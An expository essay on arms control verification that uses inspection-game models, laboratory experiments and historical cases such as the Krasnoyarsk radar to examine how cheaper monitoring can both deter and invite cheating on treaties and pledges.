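# How cheap monitoring affects compliance with arms control and restraint pledges

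## Monitoring, verification and how a cheaper check can change behaviour

In arms control, states agree to limit or give up certain weapons or military activities. The agreement may be a legally binding treaty, such as the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It may also be a voluntary pledge, which has no legal force and which a government or a company can make alone and later drop. A moratorium, or declared pause in some activity, is usually a pledge of this kind. Rivals accept limits because an arms race costs both of them a great deal and often leaves neither safer. But each could still gain by building in secret while the other held back, so each wants a way to check on the other.

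The financial cost of monitoring has fallen sharply. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, counted nearly 1,000 working nanosatellites (satellites of one to ten kilograms) in April 2021, about 80 per cent of them owned by companies and universities. A year earlier, Planet Labs had begun offering customers images that showed details half a metre across. Promises probably often hold better when anyone can look, but cheaper monitoring could also make cheating more likely in several ways.

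### Watching, judging and responding

Monitoring means collecting information about whether a party is keeping its promise. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether the parties comply. Compliance means keeping to the limit, whatever the reason, and enforcement is what others do to a party that has broken it.

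Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, describe a 1980s dispute that involved monitoring, verification, enforcement and compliance. In a 1972 treaty on missile defence, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to put large early-warning radars only on the edge of their territory, facing outward. In the early 1980s, American monitoring detected such a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. American officials judged that its position broke the treaty (verification), pressed the point for years, and reportedly warned that the Senate might reject the next treaty while the radar stood (informal enforcement). In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle it, and the Soviet Union returned to compliance.

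States can also comply with a treaty that has no verification provisions. The 2002 Moscow Treaty on strategic warheads had none. According to Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, told senators that neither side had an interest in evading the treaty, since it only recorded cuts both had already announced.

The step from monitoring to verification is partly political, even when the data are good. In 2007 Russia tested a missile with several warheads that was essentially identical to one of its single-warhead missiles. The test would normally have violated the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), but Washington apparently wanted to avoid a dispute. The two governments agreed to treat the missile as a new type, which, according to Podvig and Woolf, would be distinguished by a red-painted box on the front of its container.

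No treaty is "100% verifiable", as Woolf puts it. The American test in the 1970s was whether the United States could detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and offset it. Officials under President Reagan asked for more because they thought that even militarily harmless violations did political damage, though the two standards sounded much alike in Senate testimony. Below, detection probability means the chance that a violation, if it happens, is noticed in time to matter.

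Unilateral monitoring can be done without the monitored government's permission. For example, a satellite can photograph a missile field, and a distant seismometer can record an underground nuclear explosion. This kind of monitoring is known in treaties as "national technical means", and states would do most of it for ordinary intelligence purposes even if there were no treaty. Cooperative monitoring requires the monitored party's consent and includes inspectors visiting a base to count the warheads on a missile, sensors at a factory gate, and declarations of how many launchers exist and where. The line between the two can blur, since a government may agree to open its silo doors when the other side's satellite passes over.

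### Three senses of "cheap"

A check can be cheap because it costs little money. Commercial satellite images are the standard example, and they save money for the party doing the monitoring.

Monitoring can also require less access, so that no inspector has to visit a site. Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, proposed such a scheme to follow New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, which expired in February 2026 with no option for renewal. Russia had suspended its participation in New START and opposed intrusive inspections, so they suggested relying on satellites and on agreed displays, including the silo doors. They expected such a deal to be easier to negotiate. It would also provide less certainty, because a satellite over an open missile could count the re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads, but could not distinguish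 real ones from decoys. The count would therefore be only an upper limit on the number of warheads.

Lastly, a check can protect secrets by revealing little beyond the fact that the monitored party is complying. Vaynman compares a human inspector with a mounted camera. The host can decide where the inspector goes and for how long, but cannot control where the inspector looks or what they remember. With the camera, the two sides can agree on the line of sight and the resolution in advance.

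A check that spares a state one of these three burdens may still impose another. For decades reconnaissance satellites were extremely expensive but required no access. Drones are fairly cheap and fly without a crew, but a state that let them in could hardly be sure that they kept to the agreed route. Researchers have worked on instruments that would confirm a warhead is genuine without revealing its design, but somebody still has to bring the instrument to the warhead. The contrast is sharpest in President Eisenhower's "Open Skies" proposal of 1955, which would have put reconnaissance aircraft over both countries and no inspectors on the ground. The Soviet Union turned it down. *The politics of verification*, a 1985 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), explains that this was more than obstruction, because American planners at the time lacked good target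 data for a nuclear attack on Soviet forces and the flights would have supplied it. Scholars call this conflict between openness and security the transparency-security trade-off, and it is one reason states refuse checks that cost next to nothing.

### What a cheaper check can do for restraint

The most obvious benefit of cheaper monitoring is that it detects more violations, so fewer look worth attempting. This can work even if the monitoring is imperfect. UNIDIR points out that a violator can never be certain that it will go unnoticed, or for how long, and that several imperfect sources together can reveal more than each would separately. Hiding violations is also a burden. Woolf notes that a state that has to build special facilities to conceal forbidden weapons pays more for those weapons and may trust them less.

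Easier monitoring also makes some limits possible in the first place. Governments are reluctant to sign what they cannot check, and arms control agreements became more common as satellites and other remote sensors improved. The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty banned the nuclear explosions that the parties could monitor from outside. Underground tests stayed legal, in part because Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many on-site inspections a wider ban would need. Vaynman expects that if smaller objects become visible from orbit, states will likewise be able to negotiate over smaller weapons. A comparison of compliance before and after a new sensor arrives would miss this effect, because there was no limit to comply with before the sensor.

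Governments can also publish commercial pictures, so allies and parliaments can examine the evidence themselves. Accusations based on secret intelligence often have to be taken on trust, because releasing the proof would show the other side how it was collected.

### Six ways it can invite cheating

The temptation to cheat here means what a party gains from an unnoticed violation, compared with keeping its promise. Cheaper monitoring can increase that temptation, or weaken the restraints on it, in at least six ways.

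1. Limits go deeper. Parties that trust their monitoring may agree to larger cuts, and then each hidden weapon is worth more: fifty secret missiles hardly matter beside two thousand, and matter a great deal beside a hundred. In the model of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, which uses tariffs as its example, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty as its terms become stricter.

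2. Cheating moves elsewhere. Displacement means that forbidden activity shifts from places or forms that others watch to ones that they do not. Morić and Korda judge large-scale silo construction nearly impossible to hide now, so a government bent on cheating may turn to mobile launchers or to biological laboratories, which offer a satellite much less to photograph.

3. Violators learn what the sensors miss. In 1979 the United States feared that Moscow had obtained secret details of its reconnaissance satellites, and members of Congress asked whether satellites could still verify SALT II, the new treaty on strategic missiles and bombers. Anyone can find out much of what a commercial satellite is able to record, which makes it easier to time an activity or design a decoy.

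4. False alarms wear down trust. If one look in a thousand wrongly suggests a violation, a hundred looks a year produce one false alarm per decade, and a hundred thousand looks produce about two a week. A government that complies and faces accusations anyway has less reason to continue, while the genuine alarms become easier to wave away.

5. Exposed violations set an example. Some parties keep a limit because they believe that the others do, and cheap monitoring can reveal that this belief was wrong. UNIDIR describes the hopeful version, in which visible compliance encourages more of it; visible cheating could work the same way in reverse.

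6. Violations are seen and go unanswered. When nothing follows from detection, every party learns that the price of cheating is low. Had nobody noticed the violation, the threat of a response would at least have remained untested.

Each of the six is tested against the evidence in the following sections. Unanswered violations need a little more explaining first, because the worry about them is as old as modern arms control and has a name attached to it.

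### "After Detection—What?"

Around 1960, governments were arguing over a nuclear test ban, and nearly all the argument was about how to detect a secret test. The American strategist Fred Iklé thought this was half the problem. He explained why in a RAND Corporation study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), and in a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* essay, "After Detection—What?". A government planning to cheat also considers what will happen if it is caught, and the risk of detection will not deter a state that expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Roberts, 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*).

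Iklé distinguished two military responses. Restorative measures bring back the balance that would have existed without the agreement, while punitive measures leave the violator worse off than if it had never signed. With restoration alone, a cheater gains if undetected and breaks even if caught. If G is the gain from an undetected violation and p is the probability of detection, the cheater's expected gain is (1 − p) × G, ignoring the cost of the violation itself. This is above zero unless detection is certain. If being caught also brings a loss L, the cheater expects to lose overall once p × L is greater than (1 − p) × G. At a detection probability of one half, the loss must exceed the gain, and at nine in ten, a loss of just over a ninth of the gain is enough. Better detection therefore allows a weaker threat to deter cheating, but some threat is still necessary. Iklé was pessimistic about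 punishment because it requires the injured state to spend more on defence and risk a fiercer arms race. He also had little faith in world opinion, which he said had a short memory.

Downs and colleagues quote and dispute the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, who held that a high probability of discovery deters by itself because it shrinks the expected benefit of cheating, regardless of the prospect of sanctions. The Chayeses' argument is convincing when a violation is valuable only while it stays secret, but detection does much less to deter a state that is willing to be caught. Japan between the world wars is the usual example. American officials knew of or suspected some of its breaches of the Washington Naval Treaty, but domestic politics got in the way of a response.

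The world has more institutions for responding to cheating than it had in 1961. Roberts lists standing commissions, specialised inspectorates and a role for the UN Security Council. He also notes that cheating which endangers only one region may not bring a coalition together, and that an accuser needs to be believed. In the "Yellow Rain" affair, the Reagan administration accused Moscow and its allies of waging chemical and biological warfare in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. The accusation failed to persuade many of America's friends and left them more doubtful of later charges.

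### What each kind of evidence can show

In game theory and laboratory experiments, a researcher can change the probability of detection while holding everything else constant. A game theory model can show that a mechanism is coherent, and an experiment can show that people respond to it when a few dollars are at stake, but neither shows how a defence ministry would behave.

Case histories come closer to real decisions, since archives sometimes reveal who knew what and why they acted, but their weakness is how the cases are selected. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, written as a historical answer to Iklé, examines Germany under the Versailles treaty, the Krasnoyarsk radar, Iraq and North Korea. All four are cases of noncompliance, so they can teach a good deal about responses to violations but very little about how often monitoring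 prevented them.

Comparing many treaties reduces that problem but introduces another, because a treaty with an excellent compliance record may have required little that its members would not have done anyway. A stricter treaty that a few members cheated on may have removed more weapons. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a school board member who cuts orchestra rehearsals and is pleased to count no more wrong notes at concerts than in a district that kept its rehearsals. The orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

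The most recent evidence comes from current company pledges and new rules that require developers to report the computing power used for large AI models. This evidence is also the most limited, because the pledges and rules are too new to show how people behave once keeping a promise requires a major sacrifice.

Every historical source omits the violations that nobody found. Suppose twenty violations occur in a decade and monitoring catches a fifth, so four become known. In the next decade, monitoring improves and catches three fifths, while the number of violations falls to ten. The record now shows six, so cheating appears to have risen by half.

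## Inspection games: what theory predicts and what experiments find

Iklé's reasoning about deterrence takes the probability of detection as given. In practice, that probability depends on whether inspectors choose to look, and their choice depends on how likely cheating seems. An inspector who feels sure that nobody is cheating has little reason to pay for another visit, and a government tempted to cheat can predict this.

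Game theorists call this situation an inspection game. The subject began in arms control, when Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, asked how an inspector with a fixed number of visits should spread them over a series of events, such as tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. Later uses include tax audits, fare evasion and pollution (von Stengel, 2014, *Recursive Inspection Games*).

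### The simplest game

An inspector chooses whether to inspect, and a monitored party chooses whether to violate. Neither sees the other's choice first. An inspection costs c and catches any violation with probability d. If a violation goes undetected, the violator gains g and the inspector loses L. If the inspector catches it, the violator loses p and the violation does the inspector no harm. Compliance is worth zero to the monitored party.

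No pair of fixed choices is stable here. If the inspector always inspects, the other party complies and the inspections are a waste of money. If the inspector stops, the other party gains by cheating, which makes inspecting worthwhile again. The only equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone) is mixed, meaning that the inspector inspects with some probability and the other party cheats with some probability. Each probability has to leave the opposing side indifferent between its two options, because a side with a clear preference would always choose the option it preferred.

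Suppose the monitored party violates with probability v. An inspection then saves the inspector v × d × L on average and costs c, and the two are equal when

v = c / (dL).

Suppose the inspector inspects with probability i. A violator's chance of getting caught is i × d, so its expected gain is (1 − id)g − idp. This is zero when

i = g / (d(g + p)).

Both results are probabilities, so neither can exceed 1. This requires the cost c to be at most dL, since otherwise inspecting would not be worthwhile even if cheating were certain. It also requires d to be at least g/(g + p), since otherwise even constant inspection would not deter cheating.

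With L = 100, c = 10, d = 0.5, g = 20 and p = 60, the monitored party violates 20 per cent of the time and the inspector inspects 50 per cent of the time. The 20 per cent can also be read as the probability of a violation that an inspector could reasonably assign to a government whose motives it cannot see, since governments do not decide at random whether to cheat. The table shows the effect of changing one number.

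| Case | c | d | g | Violates | Inspects | Chance of catching a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0.5 | 20 | 20% | 50% | 25% |
| Cheaper inspection | 2 | 0.5 | 20 | 4% | 50% | 25% |
| More accurate inspection | 10 | 0.8 | 20 | 12.5% | about 31% | 25% |
| Deeper limit | 10 | 0.5 | 80 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Cutting the cost of an inspection to a fifth cuts violations to a fifth, even though the inspector inspects no more often. If the monitored party kept cheating at the old rate, inspecting every time would be worth the cost. The monitored party knows this and cheats less, until an inspection is barely worth its lower cost. More accurate inspections also reduce violations, and they let the inspector inspect less often.

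In the first three cases, a cheater's risk of being caught stays at 25 per cent, which is g/(g + p). The number of violations falls by as much as four fifths, but the share caught does not change, so judging the new technology by that share would miss its effect.

The last row shows the danger of deeper limits. With g at 80, a cheater who is inspected every time still expects to gain 0.5 × 80 − 0.5 × 60 = 10, so cheating becomes certain. The inspector keeps inspecting, since each visit costs 10 and saves an expected 50, but half of the violations go undetected. A deeper limit probably also raises L, which gives the inspector more reason to inspect but does not deter cheating. Deterrence returns only if the penalty rises above 80 or the detection probability rises above about 57 per cent.

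Making a single look cheaper does not change this limit unless the inspector spends the saving on a second look. Two independent looks, each with an even chance of success, together catch 75 per cent of violations. If each look costs 2, cheating falls from certainty to 8 per cent, the rate at which the second look's expected benefit equals its cost (0.08 × 0.25 × 100 = 2). This result depends on the looks being independent, and camouflage that fools one satellite will often fool the next.

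### Why a higher penalty may change nothing

The penalty p does not appear in the formula for violations. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, made this point about police and speeding drivers. When fines go up, drivers slow down for a while, so the police patrol less and speeding returns to its old level. In the numbers above, tripling the penalty from 60 to 180 cuts inspections from 50 to 20 per cent and leaves violations at 20 per cent.

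Tsebelis called the ordinary view, in which a harsher penalty deters by itself, the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", because it treats the police like the weather, which does not respond to what people do. He applied the same logic to economic sanctions between countries and to bosses supervising subordinates. His empirical support was thin. He cited a 1978 review of crime research for the US National Academy of Sciences that had not found firm evidence that penalties deter, which is much weaker than evidence that they do not. He advised changing the monitoring side's payoffs to reduce violations. Cheaper monitoring does that, so his argument supports the view that cheap checks help restraint.

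The result depends on several assumptions, and in arms control most of them are doubtful.

The prediction that a larger penalty does not reduce cheating holds only if the penalty is already large enough to deter cheating under constant inspection. In the deeper-limit case above, raising the penalty p from 60 to just over 80 lowers the probability of cheating from 100 to 20 per cent, and further increases have no effect.

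This result also assumes that the inspector gains nothing from the penalty. If the inspector gains f each time it catches a violation, the violation rate becomes c/(d(L + f)). Raising f from 0 to 60 lowers the rate from 20 to 12.5 per cent.

Inspection games also assume that the inspector inspects less when cheating becomes rarer. When monitoring relies on satellites that states would run anyway, there is often no effort to cut back. In that case the simpler calculation, which takes detection as given, is the better guide, and penalties matter a great deal. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Incentives for Cheating Given Imperfect Detection* (1998) takes this approach, weighing the savings from cheating against the sanctions that would follow detection. The best level of cheating for the state is high when political sanctions are small and quite low when they are large.

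William Bianco objected in *Crime and Punishment*, a published exchange (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis 1990), that a game played once is the wrong model and that the model should have the players meet repeatedly. That seems right for rival states, which remember what happened last time.

### Promising to inspect

The biggest change comes when the inspector can bind itself in advance to an inspection rate. Game theorists call this leadership. *Inspection Games*, a survey by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), describes it as a natural fit for inspection, since a state that has promised to comply can hardly announce a plan to violate. Von Stengel compares the commitment to a roulette wheel whose odds the other side can verify.

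If the inspector commits to inspecting half the time or slightly more, cheating offers no advantage over complying, and the monitored party complies. The inspection rate is the same as before, but violations drop from 20 per cent to zero, and the inspector's average loss falls from 20 to 5, all of it from the inspections themselves. Tsebelis thought his result would still hold if the police moved first. Von Stengel's proof, which builds on work by Michael Maschler in the 1960s, shows that only the inspection rate stays the same. With commitment, a higher penalty also becomes useful, because the inspector can promise fewer inspections and still deter violations.

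Cheaper monitoring reduces cheating mainly where the inspector cannot commit in advance to inspecting. Where it can, compliance is already complete and lower costs only save money, though they presumably also make the commitment easier to keep. Keeping it is difficult because, as Weissenberger (1991) pointed out in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, an inspector who has persuaded the other side to comply is tempted to stop challenging anything at all. One way to remove that temptation is a treaty that sets a schedule of visits and has a standing agency carry them out.

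Weissenberger also considered an inspector who does not know what type of government it faces. Some governments would comply even if nobody checked, some would violate whatever the risk, and some would comply only if the checks were good enough. Designing a system around deterrence makes sense when the third type is likely. Otherwise the inspector does better to weigh the evidence as it comes in, and if most governments would comply anyway, much of the verification effort is unnecessary. The formulas above describe only governments that checks can deter, so real monitoring may do less good than they predict.

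### A fixed number of inspections

In the early 1960s the United States wanted seven inspections a year to police a nuclear test ban, and the Soviet Union offered three. Dresher's model fits that dispute. A violator carries out at most one secret test among n suspicious events, and the inspector can visit m of them. The violator's payoff is 1 for a successful test and −1 for getting caught, and inspecting the right event always reveals the test. The violator can see which events the inspector visits.

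In von Stengel's general solution, the violator's expected gain with n suspicious events and m inspections is C(n − 1, m) divided by the sum of C(n, 0) through C(n, m), where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things out of n. With ten suspicious events a year, the expected gain is 0.48 with three inspections and 0.04 with seven. With a hundred events, the figures are 0.94 and 0.86, so the quarrel over three or seven inspections would hardly have mattered. Distant seismometers that could dismiss ninety of the hundred events as earthquakes would have helped far more than four extra inspections, cutting the gain with three inspections from 0.94 to 0.48. Here cheap unilateral monitoring helps by reducing the number of events that inspectors need to consider.

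Von Stengel extended the model to a party that can violate several times, for example by stealing nuclear material in small amounts until it has enough for a bomb. The inspector does not know how many thefts have already succeeded but can still follow the best schedule, which depends only on the number of periods and inspections left.

### Better tools, fewer inspections, less certain alarms

*Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* (Wittman, 1989) lists several "paradoxes of information", one of which is that the better the verification technology, the less often it will be used. In the simple game, the inspection rate likewise falls from 50 to about 31 per cent when accuracy improves, but it does not fall when inspections only become cheaper. A falling number of inspections is therefore poor evidence that a treaty is in decline.

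The game leaves out false alarms. How strongly an alarm indicates a violation depends heavily on how common violations are. Suppose a system checks 100,000 events a year, detects 90 per cent of violations and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of innocent events. If one event in a thousand is a violation, it will produce 90 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 8 per cent of its alarms will be right. If one event in ten is a violation, it will produce 9,000 true alarms and 900 false ones, and about 91 per cent will be right.

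O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, argued that a better system can make an alarm weaker evidence of cheating, because it deters cheating and so makes violations rarer. In his model, the monitored government decides whether to cheat according to a motive that the observer cannot see, and the observer decides how much evidence it needs before making an accusation. In one example, he replaced an instrument that flagged 30 per cent of violations and 20 per cent of innocent cases with one that flagged 76 and 10 per cent. Cheating fell from 53 to 12 per cent, but the share of "guilty" readings that were correct also fell, from 63 to 50 per cent. The observer was still much better off, partly because the chance of hidden cheating after an "innocent" reading fell from 50 to 3 per cent.

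O'Neill was responding to Eugene Rostow, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and had called in 1981 for provisions that would keep ambiguous situations to a minimum. O'Neill thought this mistook the purpose of verification, which is to deter violations and avoid false accusations, whether or not it leaves governments with easy decisions. He also objected to rating systems by detection probability alone, as the Pentagon had done in 1979, because a government that always accuses will detect every violation, but the treaty will collapse. Of the twelve Soviet violations that the White House alleged in 1987, he counted six where the American dispute was purely about facts, including whether underground tests had exceeded the agreed size.

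Better monitoring can even increase cheating in this model. In O'Neill's second example, the old instrument flags 44 per cent of violations and 20 per cent of innocent cases, while the new one flags 46 per cent of violations and 10 per cent of innocent cases. Yet cheating rises from 12.5 to 14.3 per cent. Because the new instrument rarely flags innocent cases, the observer can accuse more cautiously, and the other side anticipates this and cheats more. Both governments still prefer the new instrument. The increase is small, and the example shows only that better monitoring can have this effect.

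When monitoring is cheap, inspectors can reduce false alarms by checking again. In the system with 100,000 events, a second independent test with the same error rates would confirm 81 of the true alarms and about 10 of the false ones, so 89 per cent of double alarms would be correct. O'Neill gives the example of drilling for radioactivity wherever a seismic network detects a possible nuclear test.

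### When nobody knows who did it

Most arms control sensors point at a known country, so it is clear who owns a missile silo they detect. It is often unclear who launched a cyberattack, and the same would be true of some covert tests or pathogen releases. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, modelled a defender facing several possible attackers. The defender sees an imperfect signal of whether an attack happened and who was behind it, and wants to retaliate only against the guilty party.

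In one model of deterrence, an attacker can avoid blame because the defender may suspect someone else. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others attack more too. American officials said Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics, while North Korea was already a prime suspect after other operations.

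In the model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, and so does detecting more attacks when the defender can also tell who carried them out. But detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence if the attackers are hard to identify, because the added doubtful cases make the defender reluctant to act on signals that might lead it to blame the wrong party. In 1998, American investigators at first traced a series of intrusions into military computers to Iraq, but the culprits were two sixteen-year-olds in San Francisco and an eighteen-year-old Israeli.

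More precise monitoring can also weaken deterrence, even with only one suspect. Suppose a defender will retaliate if it is at least 60 per cent sure, and its alarm is right 70 per cent of the time. The defender retaliates after every alarm. Now a new instrument splits the alarms into two equal groups, one right 95 per cent of the time and the other 45 per cent. The defender stops acting on the second group because it falls below the threshold, so nearly a third of the guilty parties who set off an alarm go unpunished. This spares most of the innocent parties who would have been punished, but it also makes attacking safer. Baliga and colleagues found that committing in advance helps, as in the simple inspection game. However, the defender should not necessarily promise to retaliate more after every kind of signal, because some signals become less reliable once attacks are rarer.

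### What people do in the laboratory

Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, tested Tsebelis's prediction on 196 participants. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, describe the design in detail. Participants at the University of Leipzig first earned money in a quiz. Half then became "inspectees", paired so that each could steal from the other, and each inspectee had an inspector. Stealing earned the thief 5 points and took 10 from the victim. An inspector could spend 5 points to check and received 10 for catching a theft. Everyone kept the same role for thirty rounds, with new partners each round. The penalty was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half, and some groups faced the low penalty first and others the high one.

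Theory predicts that half of the inspectees will steal under either penalty, while inspections drop from 83 to 20 per cent as the penalty rises. Inspections did fall under the high penalty, but by much less than predicted, and theft fell too. In *Crime and Punishment*, Rauhut (2006) reported results for the same payoffs and number of participants, with theft falling by 21 percentage points and inspections by 15. Inspectors checked too little when penalties were low and too much when they were high, and thieves adapted to this. Rauhut and Junker concluded that punishment deters because people are not the perfect strategists that the theory assumes.

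This matters for Tsebelis's argument, because a penalty loses its deterrent effect only if inspectors relax fully. Real inspectors have habits, budgets and rules, and may well be as slow to relax as the Leipzig participants. The finding is less directly relevant to cheap monitoring, because Rauhut's experiment changed the penalty but not the price of an inspection.

*Encouraging Compliance* (Daniele Nosenzo and colleagues, 2014) compared fines with bonuses in another laboratory inspection game. Fines again reduced violations, this time as theory had predicted. In an experiment where employers could reward or punish employees whether or not they had inspected them, rewards worked better than sanctions.

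### When monitoring feels like distrust

None of these models allows for resentment. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld had one student, the agent, decide how much of 120 points to pass to another, the principal, for whom each point was worth double. The principal could leave the agent free or impose a minimum. Imposing a minimum of 5 points lowered the average transfer from about 25 points to about 12, while imposing a minimum of 20 raised it from about 17 to about 25.

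Later repetitions of the weaker versions, with several hundred students, found the same resentment but less of it, usually too little to outweigh the direct benefit of control. So control probably does cause resentment, but the original experiment probably exaggerated the effect.

Michèle Belot and Marina Schröder (2016), in *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, studied monitoring outside the laboratory. They hired students for a real job, identifying euro coins, and monitored only the quality of their work, not their punctuality. Monitoring improved quality only when mistakes brought harsh penalties. With or without harsh penalties, the monitored students became less punctual, apparently in return for the distrust. This displacement was mild, because theft, the more serious offence, did not increase. About one in ten students took coins whether or not they were monitored.

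### From students to states

The laboratory results are most useful as a warning against assuming that governments will behave as the equilibrium prescribes, since penalties deterred thieves even in a game where theory predicts they would not. The sizes of the effects do not carry over to governments. A defence ministry has analysts, files on the other side's past behaviour and months to think, which might bring it closer to the theory. But its offices do not always agree, and an inspection agency may keep inspecting because that is its job.

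Rauhut's participants met new partners every round, whereas Moscow and Washington have faced each other for decades and can punish a violation years later in a different negotiation. Of the experimental findings, resentment of monitoring probably applies least to arms control. Falk and Kosfeld's principals controlled agents who could not control them in return, but treaty inspections are usually mutual, and a government that sends inspectors abroad has little reason to take offence at receiving them. Governments do complain that inspections show distrust, but the complaint can also be a pretext for hiding something.

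The students in these experiments also could not refuse monitoring. A government can refuse an inspection, or refuse to sign the treaty that provides for it, and the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman built a bargaining model around this possibility.

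## Why monitoring that costs little money can still be refused

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) examined why rivals seldom agree to limit their arms, even though arming is so expensive that they should usually prefer to. They found that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, does not fully account for this, because a state can calm that fear by letting its rival inspect. With enough access, the rival would notice a violation at once and would hardly need trust. So they asked why states do not simply allow that access.

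### A builder and a watcher

In the model, two states disagree over how to divide something valuable, such as territory or influence. One state, the builder, can acquire new weapons, and the other, the watcher, wants to prevent this. In each period the watcher either proposes a division or acts against the builder at some loss to itself, for example by invading, imposing sanctions or building up its own arms. If the watcher proposes a division, the builder decides whether to open itself to cooperative monitoring, accepts or rejects the proposal, and then chooses whether to arm in secret. Each period of arming costs money and has a modest chance of success. If the builder succeeds, it makes this known because it wants to use its new strength in bargaining, and the watcher has to offer more from then on.

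Without a deal, the builder acquires weapons, and the watcher either tolerates this or responds in a way that also hurts itself. Under a deal, the builder holds back and gets a better share than it would without one. If the watcher catches it cheating, the builder loses that better share and both states go back to what they would have done without a deal. The watcher can also break the deal by attacking or out-arming the builder once it has learned the builder's secrets.

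### The least monitoring that works

Suppose the builder admits no inspectors, so the watcher has only satellites, spies and other unilateral monitoring. Coe and Vaynman proved that a deal is possible exactly when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V].

The symbols mean the following:

- δ is how much a payoff in the next period is worth today, as a fraction.
- λ is the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds.
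- τ is the chance that the watcher detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- S is the surplus, meaning what the two states together save by avoiding the arming and conflict that would occur without a deal.
- k is what one period of arming costs the builder.
- W is what the builder can expect, over all later periods, once it has the new weapons.
- V is what it can expect if the watcher catches it before then and the deal ends.

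The first bracketed expression is the chance that the cheating comes to light, either because it succeeds or because the watcher catches it. The left side is therefore what a cheater expects to lose. The reward at stake can be no larger than S, because a watcher that gave more than S would be better off without a deal. The right side is the temptation to cheat, minus the cost of trying.

For example, let δ be 0.95, which makes the disputed goods worth 20 in total if each period is worth 1, and let λ and k both be 0.1. Assume that an arms race would leave the watcher with 12 and the builder with 6 and destroy the remaining 2, so S is 2. Assume also that a newly armed builder could expect 14, so the gain W − V is 8. These values of S and the gain are illustrative assumptions. The right side is then 0.66 and the left side is 0.19 + 1.71τ, so the watcher needs a detection probability of about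 0.28. If the gain rises to 12, the watcher needs about 0.50.

A tighter limit raises the gain from cheating in this way. Coe and Vaynman point out that a cap of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons change the balance of power much more when the other side has none. In the example, if a new sensor raised the probability of detection from 0.30 to 0.45, the cap would remain enforceable, but the ban still would not be. Governments that signed the ban anyway because of the improvement should expect cheating.

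How quickly a country can arm also matters. If λ doubles to 0.2 and the gain stays at 8, the watcher needs a detection probability of about 0.68. A country with an advanced nuclear industry is in roughly this position, since it could build a bomb quickly once it decided to.

In the online appendix, Coe and Vaynman let both states arm and watch each other, so a single surplus has to deter both from cheating. If both have the builder's original numbers and S is still 2, each needs a 0.66 chance of catching the other. But a two-sided race probably destroys more, which would make S larger, and if S is 4 the requirement falls back to 0.28. Good monitoring of one side also makes up for poor monitoring of the other. With S at 2, if one country were so open that its rival would certainly catch it cheating, that country would need only a 0.48 chance of catching its rival.

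Unlike the players in the simple inspection game, the builder never cheats under a deal that meets the condition. In this model, better monitoring therefore makes new agreements possible but doesn't change the compliance rate within existing ones. The model also leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman note that a modest number would not change their results much, but that more frequent false alarms make a deal harder to sustain.

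### The most monitoring that is safe

Suppose satellites alone give the watcher a detection probability of 0.20, but it needs 0.28. The builder would then have to admit inspectors, who might raise the probability to 0.35. But inspectors also see things unrelated to the treaty. They may learn which sites to bomb, how ready the builder's forces are and whom to recruit as an agent, all of which would improve the watcher's prospects in a conflict.

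In the example, the watcher expected 12 from a conflict while the builder was closed to inspectors. The builder could expel the inspectors and arm openly, which would be worth about 6.7 to it. The two sides have only 20 to share, so no division can satisfy both once the watcher expects more than about 13.3 from a conflict. If inspections raise what the watcher expects from a conflict to 12.5 at the builder's expense, a deal still works, although the detection probability it needs rises to about 0.30. If they raise it to 14, the watcher would do better by exploiting what it has learned. The builder foresees this and refuses inspections, even if they are free.

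A deal with inspections needs enough openness to detect cheating, but not so much that the watcher's prospects in a conflict improve too far. Coe and Vaynman call the minimum the transparency requirement and the maximum the security requirement, and a deal is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. Deeper limits raise the minimum and lower the maximum. When the gain from cheating rises from 8 to 12, the minimum detection probability rises, and the deal fails if the watcher's prospects in a conflict exceed about 12.9.

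In Coe and Vaynman's account, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, if inspections revealed nothing of military use to the watcher. With perfect monitoring, a builder that started to arm would face the same response, at the same speed, as it would without a deal. The watcher would therefore lose nothing by signing, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race in the meantime. So temptation blocks agreements only when inspections also risk revealing militarily useful information.

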